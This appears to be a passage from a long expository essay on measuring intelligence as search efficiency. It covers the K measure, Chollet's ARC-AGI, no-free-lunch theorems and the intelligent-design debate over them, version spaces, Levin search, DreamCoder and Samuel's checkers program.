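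All these values are above zero, so the amoeba does better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the objection that this is obvious, and answer that K turns a truism into a quantity that people can calculate, compare and prove wrong. That is a reasonable aim, but in this case K depends more on the width of the dish than on anything about the amoeba. An experimenter could do better by using the same dish to time both normal cells and mutants that can't detect the signal. This would measure the blind cost directly, without the formula.

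### The flatworm

The second case is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride, which interferes with the channels that carry ions through cell membranes, destroys the heads of about 83 percent of these worms within 72 hours. The data come from Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019), who kept the worms in barium. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal heads that could tolerate the chemical. In these heads, about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 listed coding sequences (roughly, its genes) had changed their level of activity. Worms do not normally encounter barium in this form, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it.

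Chis-Ciure and Levin supposed that tolerance requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. They imagined that 10^5 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours, the time between divisions. Covering all the combinations would take 5.6 × 10^22 rounds, or about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10^21, so K is about 21.

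They call this a minimum because some of their assumptions make the blind search much easier. It has 10^5 cells working in parallel, and it draws only from the 2,700 genes that changed. If the ten genes were drawn from the full list of 138,026, K would be about 38. But other assumptions make the blind search harder. For example, nobody has shown that tolerance takes ten genes, and if it took five, K would be below 9.

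The most important assumption is that only one combination works. A blind search can stop at the first success, so how long it takes depends on how common successes are. If one combination in 10^12 worked, the cells would need about ten million rounds on average, or 34,000 years, and K would be about 5.5. If one in a million worked, they would need ten rounds, or twelve and a half days. That is faster than the worms, so K would be below zero.

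| Combinations that give tolerance | Average time for the blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| One in 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| One in 10^12 | 34,000 years | 5.5 |
| One in 27 million | 11 months | 1 |
| One in a million | 12.5 days | −0.5 |

The third row shows the result if three particular genes were enough and the other seven could be anything. This is plausible, because nerve cells can produce much the same electrical behaviour with quite different mixtures of ion channels, so there may be many ways to compensate for a blocked one. But changing ten genes at random could easily harm the worm, which would make successes rarer. Until we estimate how common successes are, we can't treat 21 as a minimum or even be sure that K is positive.

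The other numbers matter much less. If the cells divided every 6 hours instead of every 30, K would fall by only 0.7. Chis-Ciure and Levin similarly say that uncertainty about how freely the amoeba wanders changes K by less than 0.13. Because K is a logarithm, errors of this size have little effect on it, but an error of 15 or 20 orders of magnitude in the number of solutions would have a large one.

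### Choosing the baseline

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison. An unfairly handicapped blind search makes the organism look more intelligent than it is, and an unfairly favoured one makes it look less intelligent. They therefore require both searches to have the same permitted moves and the same costs.

This rule doesn't determine what the states are. For example, in a small piece of brain with 10^4 neurons and 10^6 connections, a blind search could move through possible connection strengths, firing rates, or sequences of individual signals. These spaces differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and K changes with them. All three describe the same tissue, so the choice depends on what the investigator thinks the tissue is searching for.

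Choosing whether to measure time or energy has a similar effect. Chis-Ciure and Levin want K to measure physical work, such as the energy a cell uses, but they calculated both of their examples in seconds. This may not matter much for the amoeba, since a cell probably uses energy at a similar rate whether it wanders or follows a signal. It could matter a lot for a worm rebuilding its head, because a search that saves time by running thousands of trials at once might save no energy.

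They think that forcing people to state such choices is an advantage of K, and this view has some merit. Anyone can rework the flatworm calculation because they set out its assumptions. People can argue indefinitely about whether a flatworm is intelligent, but an experiment could help resolve a disagreement about how many combinations of genes confer tolerance. Researchers might change random sets of the genes and see how many of the worms survive.

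K is hard to compare across amoebae, worms and brains because it depends on how each problem is described. A worm with a K of 21 and an amoeba with a K of 2 seem to be 19 orders of magnitude apart, but most of the gap comes from describing the worm's problem as a choice among gene combinations and the amoeba's as a walk across a dish. The amoeba's task could also be described as choosing the right sequence of 33 pseudopods, each in one of eight directions, which gives 8^33, or about 6 × 10^29, possible sequences. If only one of them counted as correct, the amoeba would have a higher K than the worm. That would be absurd, since many routes lead to the patch, but the worm's K of 21 depends on the same assumption.

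### Who gets the credit

Even if we knew the worm's K, we would have to decide whether it measures the worm's search or evolution's. Evolution gave the worm its ion channels, its stem cells and the circuits that control its genes, which may contain general responses to disturbed electrical activity that happen to work against barium. In that case, much of the search took place during the evolution of the worm's ancestors, and the worm spent most of the 37 days growing a head.

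Emmons-Bell and colleagues measured gene activity in heads that had already regrown, so their data do not settle whether the worms searched for a pattern that worked or made a fixed response. Measuring gene activity every few days during regrowth would help. If different worms went through different patterns before arriving at one that worked, this would suggest a search. If they all made the same changes in the same order, it would look more like a fixed response.

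The worms also don't seem to keep what they find. After 30 days in fresh water they lose their tolerance, and a second dose of barium destroys their heads within 24 hours. Chis-Ciure and Levin take this to show that the change is flexible and not fixed in the genes. It doesn't show whether a worm would solve the problem faster the second time, which is a more interesting question if intelligence involves learning.

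Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with Deep Blue in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Its programmers did their work once, but the program has to search again in every game. When people see that a simple program can produce many solutions, they tend to be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. If we measure the program's own search, however, we count the bits of optimization it produces in each game.

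One way to share out the credit is to count the tries it took to acquire a method and spread them over the problems that the method solves. Suppose the burglar made 10,000 failed tries before he noticed that the dials click. If we count all of these toward the first safe, it took him 10,500 tries, and K is 15.7. The average falls with each safe he opens, as it should, and over a thousand safes it is 510 tries, which makes K almost 17.

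For the worm, we would also have to count the search that evolved its way of regulating genes. That search involved an enormous number of ancestors, but they were also solving thousands of other problems, and nobody knows how much of it to count toward the barium problem. K for a single worm over 37 days still measures how well its inherited equipment works now, not how efficiently evolution found that equipment.

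### Charging for prior knowledge

François Chollet tried to remove inherited advantages from the measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can buy almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In outline, the score for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

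generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He then gave each task a weight and averaged over the tasks and the different ways of training the learner for them.

All three quantities are fractions of the information in a solution, which Chollet measured by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the required skill. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the learner has before training. Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives during training and did not already have. If the learner doesn't absorb something and has to see it again, that information counts twice. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is missing from the shortest perfect solution to the training examples. It is low if an apprentice burglar practises on five safes and then faces a sixth of the same make, and higher if he then faces a bicycle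 lock.

Suppose the solution takes 1,000 bits, and the best answer to the training examples supplies 400 of them, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with 100 bits of the solution and receives 1,100 bits of relevant information in training, some of it repeated. Her score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. Another starts with 600 bits and receives 900. His score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.4. Both reach the same level of skill. He needed less training, but she scores higher because her starting knowledge and training add up to less information than his.

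This measure deals with several of the problems that K leaves open. The owner of the safe gets little credit for using the combination on his card, because it was prior knowledge. The burglar gets credit for learning that safes click, but not for opening the hundredth safe the same way. A worm whose response to barium was already in its regulatory circuits would have a lot of prior knowledge in the denominator.

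The formula is much harder to apply than K, though. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the three quantities exactly, and we have little idea how even to estimate them for a worm. Chollet also left out computing time, energy and the risks a learner takes, which he recognised as important but treated as separate kinds of efficiency. A system that needed a thousand years of calculation to learn from three examples could therefore get a high score.

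Chollet could not calculate his measure, so he designed a test based on the same ideas, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks are unfamiliar, which limits the value of practice. They also require only basic knowledge that nearly everybody has, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, so prior knowledge is roughly equal and does not have to be measured.

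At first, the test's scoring did not count how much searching a program did. The winner of its first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks with a brute-force search through possible programs. This method looks efficient if we count only experience, because it uses very few examples, but it looks inefficient if we also count the candidate programs it tries.

A later version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9 percent with software that also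 preserved its earlier reasoning.

Counting actions, like Legg and Hutter's measure, accounts for the experience a player uses but not the computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore also plots the cost per task against the score. The comparison with people also leaves out most of what each side already knew. A model has trained on an enormous quantity of text and other material, and an adult has had decades of experience, some of it with computer games. Using unfamiliar games makes this knowledge less useful but doesn't measure how much of it each player had.

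## How evidence and assumptions narrow a space of hypotheses

The burglar who opened five of one family's safes suspects that the family uses birthdays as combinations. But it might use birthdays for its first five safes and random numbers for the rest. Both rules fit the five combinations perfectly, so he can't choose between them on the evidence alone. If he tries birthdays on the sixth safe, he is relying on an assumption. Machine learning researchers use the term inductive bias for the assumptions that make a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well.

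The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" as a neutral term for a learner's assumptions. He argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without any bias can only remember its examples and has no grounds for predicting anything new. Searches need assumptions for much the same reason.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, may or may not contain a coin. One searcher opens the boxes in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, A, B, and each stops at the first coin. Averaged over the eight possible arrangements of coins, both searchers open the same number of boxes.

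| Boxes with coins | Boxes opened in order A, B, C | Boxes opened in order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

Both searchers open 1.75 boxes on average, and so would anyone using one of the other four orders. Choosing the next box based on what they have found doesn't help either. Suppose a searcher may open two boxes and wants as many coins as possible. She opens A, then B if A had a coin and C if it didn't. Over the eight arrangements she finds one coin on average, the same as if she always opened A and B.

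In the general theorem, a problem f gives a value to every candidate, and d is the sequence of values that a method finds in its first m tests. For any two methods a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible f. Since every sequence of results is as common under one method as under the other, no way of scoring the results can separate them. The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates and values. It also counts only tests of new candidates and ignores computing time. One consequence is that a method that always moves to better candidates is no better at finding the best one, on average, than a method that always moves to worse ones.

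Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, pointed out that choosing a problem at random from all possible problems is the same as choosing the value of each candidate independently. A searcher therefore learns nothing about the remaining candidates from the values it has already seen. He compared this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another. Newell and Simon had made the same point informally, saying that nobody can search well if solutions are scattered at random.

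### Problems with structure

Now suppose the boxes stand in a row, and the row changes from coins to empty boxes, or the reverse, at most once. This rules out two of the eight arrangements (a coin only in B, and coins only in A and C). Someone who opens the boxes from left to right opens 11 boxes in total across the remaining six arrangements. Someone who starts with the two ends opens only 9, because she knows that if both ends are empty, the middle must be empty too.

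According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods do equally well on a restricted set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which candidate has which value in any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. The six arrangements are not closed under permutation. If A and B have coins, swapping the contents of B and C puts the coins in A and C, which is one of the excluded arrangements.

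Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements are closed with three boxes, and 31 of 65,535 with four. These figures don't prove much by themselves, because the problems people have to solve aren't chosen at random. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that real problems usually have neighbouring candidates, such as two delivery routes that differ in one stop, and limits on how much the value can change between neighbours. If a limit rules out the steepest possible changes, the set is not closed.

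Wolpert and Macready stressed that to benefit from structure in a problem, the searcher has to know about it and choose a method that suits it. Someone who always opens the boxes from left to right gets no benefit from the pattern in the row.

### A preference for simple rules

A similar theorem holds for learning. If all possible ways of labelling a set of pictures "cat" or "not cat" are equally likely, any learner will on average correctly label half of the pictures it has not yet seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that this theorem has little bearing on real data, which are compressible. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is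 at most about one in 500,000.

Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on ordinary datasets and used them to compress the labels. Most of the labels shrank to well below their original size, which would be practically impossible if they were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did untrained language models with random connection strengths.

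They concluded that one learner with a general preference for simple rules can handle many subjects. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) supports this with a proof that some learners beat others on average if simpler problems are more likely. None of this can show that the world will stay simple, because using past regularities to justify a belief in future ones is the circular reasoning that David Hume described in the eighteenth century. People had also thought these datasets worth collecting, and they seldom collect data in which they expect no pattern.

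### Does a successful search need a designer?

Some opponents of Darwinian evolution have drawn a much larger conclusion from these theorems. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, argued in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) that a search can do consistently better than chance only if it incorporates information about the problem. They measured this "active information" in bits:

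active information = log2 (q ÷ p)

where p is the chance that a blind search will succeed and q is the chance that the search under study will.

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a person who can make eight tries. A blind search has a chance of 8 in 100,000. If the person knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations are left and her chance is 32 times as high, at 8 in 3,125, so the active information is 5 bits. If she believes that the digits are all odd when they are all even, she has no chance. Active information resembles Chis-Ciure and Levin's K, but it compares two searches' chances of success rather than the resources they use.

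This much is uncontroversial, but there is a dispute about where the information comes from. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argued that a good search has to be found too, and that finding one is no easier than solving the original problem. The chance of success averaged over all possible searches is p, so at most a fraction p ÷ q of them can have a chance of q or better. Otherwise the average would be higher than p. For the lock, at most one search in 32 is as good as knowing that the digits are even. A search with 100 bits of active information would be rarer than one in 10^30. The same reasoning applies to the search for a search, and so on without end.

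Marks thought this regress pointed to "an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer". *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), a post on the blog Panda's Thumb, quotes the passage from his website. His colleague Winston Ewert argued that if evolution was likely to produce birds, we have to explain why the world contained a bird-making process, which is at least as improbable as a bird. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski now presents the conservation of information as a law of nature similar to the second law of thermodynamics.

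Critics have mostly accepted the theorems and rejected the inference. Häggström's reply to an earlier book by Dembski also applies here. A fitness landscape assigns to every possible DNA sequence the fitness (expected reproductive success) of an organism that has it. Häggström argued that in a typical random landscape, changing one letter of your DNA would be as bad as replacing all three billion letters at random. If real landscapes were like this, we would all be dead, given how often mutations occur in people. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows a process that keeps small improvements to make progress.

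Dembski answered that if the landscape isn't random, a designer must have arranged it. Häggström replied that there is no reason to expect nature to produce a random landscape. Scientists who build probability models rarely find that all conceivable arrangements are equally likely. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary mechanisms usually explain why. Häggström's reply is convincing because treating all possibilities as equally likely can describe our ignorance without describing how the outcome was produced. A burglar who doesn't know a lock's combination can reasonably treat every combination as equally likely, but that doesn't show that the combination was chosen at random.

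Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, added that most of the searches in Dembski and Marks's average are nothing like evolution. Some don't use fitness at all, and others select less fit organisms. They imagined a simple creature with 1,000 letters of DNA, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. In each generation, it changes into its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than it is. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have reached the fittest sequence of all. In English's simulations on completely random fitness landscapes, the creature typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98 percent of all sequences.

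On a random landscape, the creature does no better per test than random draws, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. It achieves these numbers by examining 3,000 neighbours at every step. Someone who drew 3,001 sequences at random would have the same chance of including the fittest one, and the best of 5,000 random draws is on average also better than 99.98 percent of sequences. Felsenstein and English were answering an argument about outcomes alone, so their comparison was fair as a reply, but smoothness is what makes the search efficient. If every letter contributed separately to fitness, the creature would reach the best of about 10^602 sequences in at most 1,000 steps, after examining about three million. Felsenstein and English attributed smoothness to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact weakly, so that most genes do not strongly affect what the others do.

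Jeavons (2022) argued in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms* that experience with simulated evolution strengthens the case that evolution needs fine-tuning, and this experience supports that view better than the theorems do. Computer scientists who use simulated evolution to solve problems usually have to adjust their programs a great deal before the programs work, and landscapes in which each part contributes separately are very unusual. For example, once a key fits a lock, changing either one alone makes the pair worse, so a search that makes one small change at a time gets stuck. But a programmer is trying to solve a particular problem, whereas a species only has to survive and need never find the best design. Why physics produces smooth landscapes at all is a question for cosmology, as Felsenstein and English remarked, and a theorem about averages over all searches cannot answer it.

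### Version spaces

Assumptions determine which hypotheses a learner starts with, and evidence then rules out some of them. In a method Mitchell developed in the 1970s, the learner keeps track of all the starting hypotheses that still fit the data, a set he named the version space.

Suppose a dog barks at some visitors, and its owner wants to know the rule. Each visitor is tall or short, wears a hat or doesn't, and carries a bag or doesn't, so there are eight kinds of visitor. If any pattern of barking is possible, there are 2^8, or 256, hypotheses. The owner assumes the rule is a list of requirements, such as "short, with a bag". Each of the three features can then be required, forbidden or irrelevant, which leaves 3^3, or 27, hypotheses.

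The dog barks at a tall visitor with a hat and a bag. A rule that fits can mention only features this visitor has, so eight rules are left. The dog then ignores a tall visitor with a bag but no hat. This removes every rule that doesn't require a hat, leaving four: "hat", "tall with a hat", "hat and bag", and "tall with a hat and a bag".

The owner can remember only the most general rule ("hat") and the most specific ("tall with a hat and a bag") instead of all four, because every rule between them also fits. Larger problems may have several most general or most specific rules, but usually far fewer of these than rules in between.

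Under all four rules, the dog ignores anyone without a hat, so the owner can already predict how it will react to three kinds of visitor she has never seen. She couldn't do this without her assumption, because the same two observations would leave 64 of the 256 patterns, and for each unseen kind of visitor, the dog would bark in 32 of them and stay silent in the other 32.

She can also choose whom to invite next. A short visitor with a hat and a bag would split the four rules evenly, since two predict barking and two don't. A short visitor with a hat but no bag is a worse choice, because three of the four rules predict silence, so silence would remove only one. She invites the visitor with the bag and the dog barks, which leaves "hat" and "hat and bag". Inviting the visitor without a bag would now identify the rule, because the dog would bark if the rule is "hat" and stay silent if it is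 "hat and bag". When every question splits the remaining hypotheses in half, 20 questions are enough to find one among about a million.

The method fails if the assumption is wrong. If the dog barks at anyone with a hat *or* a bag, no rule on the owner's list is correct, and the version space will eventually be empty. One mistaken observation can also permanently remove the correct rule.

People often choose their questions badly. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three, and he would say whether each one fitted. The rule was "any increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12, but that set fits both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 10 would separate them, because it fits only the actual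 rule. Only six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, while 22 announced at least one wrong rule and one announced none.

### How many examples are enough

A learner can't always choose the examples, and it may have to take them as they come. A standard result in the theory of learning gives the number that is enough in that case:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, and |H| is the number of hypotheses the learner started with. The highest acceptable error rate on new cases is ε, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of ending up with a rule that exceeds that rate. The formula assumes that some hypothesis in H is correct, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new cases.

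The proof starts with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Such a rule agrees with one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

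Suppose the learner will accept an error rate of 5 percent and a 5 percent risk of exceeding that rate. With 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, it needs 338 examples. If an assumption cuts the list to 2^10, or 1,024, it needs 199. The assumption removes more than 99.9 percent of the hypotheses but only 41 percent of the examples, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The reduction in computation can be much larger, since a learner that checks every hypothesis in turn has about a thousandth as many to check.

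An assumption reduces the number of examples a learner needs only if the learner makes it before seeing the data. A burglar who looks at five combinations and then decides to consider only the rules that fit them still needs just as many examples.

### Searching through programs

If the hypotheses are computer programs, there are infinitely many of them, and running them one at a time from the shortest up doesn't work because some never stop. Leonid Levin described a solution in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). His method runs many programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time.

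The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, a program of length L gets 2^(k − L) steps, provided that L is no greater than k. A 3-bit program gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and four in round 5, when 5-bit programs get their first. As long as no program is the beginning of another, each round takes at most 2^k steps. A solution that is L bits long and needs t steps to run and check therefore turns up after a total of roughly

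2^L × t

steps, give or take a small factor. The method doesn't always find the shortest solution first. A 10-bit program that takes a million steps costs about 10^9, while a 20-bit program that takes 100 steps costs about 10^8, so the longer one appears earlier.

Levin search requires no information about the problem except a way to check an answer. Without other information to narrow the search, it takes about 2^L times as long as running the solution, where L is the solution's length in bits. Suppose programs are built from 16 possible instructions, so that each instruction takes 4 bits, and the solution is ten instructions, or 40 bits, long. If the solution runs for 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second will need almost 13 days to find it.

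Adding a library of 16 routines that were useful on earlier problems gives 32 things to choose from, so each choice takes 5 bits. If the solution now needs only three choices, it is 15 bits long. The search is then 2^25, or about 3 × 10^7, times shorter and takes about three hundredths of a second. On a problem where none of the routines helps, the solution still takes ten instructions, but at 5 bits each it is 50 bits long, and the search takes about 36 years. The library is an inductive bias that helps only if new problems resemble old ones.

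### Learning a library

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), Jürgen Schmidhuber made Levin's method learn from the solutions it finds. His program, OOPS, stores each solution permanently. Later programs can call these solutions or copy parts of them, and can also change how likely the search is to try particular instructions. OOPS spends about half its time trying to extend its latest solution to the new problem and the other half looking for a fresh program that solves all the problems so far. If the old solutions are useless, the search takes only about twice as long as it would without them.

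Schmidhuber first had it print some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, for up to 30 discs. The solution for 30 discs takes 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion, but the program that generates them is short and, like the program for the first task, can work by calling itself. Schmidhuber chose the instructions and the order of the tasks, so part of the saving came from his choices, as it comes from the teacher's choices in Rosa and Feyereisl's guided learning.

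OOPS reused whole solutions and pieces of them as it found them. DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2021) looked for what its solutions had in common, repeating three stages. It searched for programs that solved a set of problems, then rewrote them to find shared parts and added the most useful parts to its library. Finally, it trained a neural network to guess which parts a problem would need, using both problems it had solved and problems it made up by running random programs from the library.

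While learning to process lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a routine for filtering a list, used it to build one for finding the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort the whole list. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same sorting program by brute force from the original instructions would take more than 10^72 years. Brute force is a very weak baseline, though, since people who write sorting programs don't start from single instructions either. In another test, DreamCoder found programs for 93 percent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities after eight rounds of learning.

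More recent systems often keep what they learn inside a language model. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, which uses a language model to write and revise programs for the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and then trains the model on the results. SOAR can also learn from failures, because a program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle is a correct answer to a puzzle whose solution is that output. It solved 52 percent of the public test puzzles. Unlike the shortcuts in DreamCoder's library, SOAR's are spread over the model's connection strengths, so nobody can list them or count how many bits each one saves.

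### How people search

People can't keep a large version space in their heads. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) studied how people work out which parts of a system affect which others. A system with three parts has 25 possible causal diagrams without loops, and one with four parts has 543. The participants' answers fitted a model in which a learner holds one diagram at a time and changes it a little when new evidence conflicts with it. This is a local search, so the diagram a learner ends up with can depend on the one they started with.

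Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024) tested this dependence in *A Model of Conceptual Bootstrapping in Human Cognition*, in four experiments with 570 people. Participants saw a "magic egg" change the length of a stick. In the main version, the egg multiplied the stick's number of segments by its own number of stripes and then subtracted its number of spots, so an egg with two stripes and one spot turned three segments into five. Some people began with simple examples that showed only part of the rule and then saw examples that required all of it. Others saw the same examples with the harder ones first.

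People who began with the simple examples were more likely to find the full rule. Zhao and colleagues explained this with a model that stores a useful idea, such as multiplying by the stripes, and builds the next hypothesis from it, much as DreamCoder uses its library. People who saw the hard examples first had no stored idea to build on. They often settled on a different rule and tended to keep it even after seeing the simple examples. In the dog example, by contrast, the owner would have arrived at the same four rules whichever visitor came first.

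## Shortcuts learned from solving problems

The people who saw the simple examples of the magic egg first kept an idea from them and built the full rule on it. A searcher can also learn other kinds of shortcuts. An experienced chess player has learned to estimate how good a position is, so she can usually tell at a glance who is winning. She has learned to rank moves, so three or four plausible ones occur to her before the rest. She remembers some sequences of moves, so she can play familiar checkmates without working them out again. She has also learned some subgoals, which are positions from which she knows how to win, and she steers towards them.

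### Estimating how good a position is

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program he wrote at IBM. He calculated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, normally at least three, and scored the positions it reached.

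The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces the program had than its opponent and how freely each side could move. The program assumed the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it, and worked backwards from the scores to pick its move. If the scores are good estimates, the program doesn't have to search to the end of the game.

The program learned partly by rote. It stored the positions it met in play, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a later search reached a stored position after three moves, the stored score already took account of three more, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead while searching only three. After many games it had about 53,000 positions on tape. It opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated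 that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions.

Samuel also had the program adjust its weights, because better weights help in every position, while a stored position helps only if that exact position comes up again. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the result of looking ahead from the new one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and kept replacing the one that seemed least useful. With eight to ten hours of play, it could learn to play better than Samuel.

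Samuel still had to define progress for his checkers program. He set a fixed rule that having more pieces was good, and remarked that with the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at losing. He also had to make the program finish games it was winning. With two kings against one, almost every move leads to another winning position, so a program that chooses moves only by their score can keep moving forever without winning. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing a position's score for each move needed to reach it.

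### Ranking the moves

However good the estimate is, the number of positions to score grows quickly with each move the searcher looks ahead. A chess player typically has about 35 options at each move, so looking six moves ahead produces 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. If the searcher ranks the moves and keeps only the best three each time, 729 lines are left.

The ranking will sometimes be wrong, however. If the right move is among the best three 95 percent of the time, and mistakes at different moves are independent, the right line is kept through all six moves only about 74 percent of the time. To keep it 95 percent of the time, the right move would have to be among those kept more than 99 percent of the time at each step. Keeping more moves makes this easier. Keeping five leaves 15,625 lines, which is about 118,000 times fewer than the full search.

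Samuel took this risk in his later work. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes several ways of discarding moves early so that the program could look much further ahead. The program played far better than before but still could not beat the masters.

A ranking can also save work when it is used only to choose which moves to examine first. Suppose a player has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering another. If the first reply she looks at loses her queen for nothing, she can reject the move without checking the other 34 replies, because her opponent would never choose one that was better for her. Programs do this with alpha-beta pruning. If they always examine the best moves first, looking six moves ahead means evaluating 85,749 final positions instead of 1.8 billion, and the answer is the same. A bad ranking makes the search slower,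 and examining the worst moves first saves nothing, but the program still finds the best line within the depth it searches.

### Subgoals and stored sequences

A subgoal divides one long search into shorter ones. If a solver knows the position it must reach halfway through a six-move solution, it can look for two sequences of three moves. With 35 options at each move, the two searches cover about 86,000 sequences, roughly as many as alpha-beta pruning examines for six moves with perfect ordering. The clicks of Simon's safe provide ten subgoals, which the burglar can reach one at a time because each dial stays where he leaves it.

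Rubik's Cube has obvious subgoals too, since one could try to put the pieces in place one at a time. But each turn of a face moves eight pieces, so placing the next one usually disturbs those already in place. Richard Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, described such subgoals as non-serializable. Methods that remove one difference after another, like the one Newell and Simon's algebra student used, fail on them because the solver has to undo some progress before making more.

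Korf's remedy was the macro-operator, or macro, a stored sequence of moves that the solver uses as a unit. A macro can disturb pieces already in place as long as it puts them back by the end. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program that found such sequences on its own. Its solutions were as short as or shorter than those people used.

The program also solved the eight puzzle, using only 35 macros. In this puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a frame of nine squares, and a move slides a tile into the gap. There are 181,440 solvable arrangements. The solver first brings the gap to its proper square, then tile 1, then tile 2, and so on. The gap can start in any of eight wrong squares, so the first step needs eight macros. Tile 1 can then be in any of seven wrong squares, tile 2 in any of six, and so on down to two for tile 6, which brings the total to 35.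 Once tile 6 is in place, the last two tiles must already be right. The program can therefore solve any arrangement by looking up at most seven macros in a table, and it no longer has to search. Counted the same way, Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, needs about 240 macros.

Strategies of this kind produce longer solutions, typically 50 to 100 turns of the cube, although mathematicians have since shown that 20 are always enough. They might still do very well by Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition, which requires only finding an adequate solution quickly. Korf also differed from Lenat and Feigenbaum about where knowledge comes from. Chemists had supplied Dendral's rules, whereas Korf proposed that a program could use general methods to acquire knowledge of many different subjects, and he offered the search for macros as one such method.

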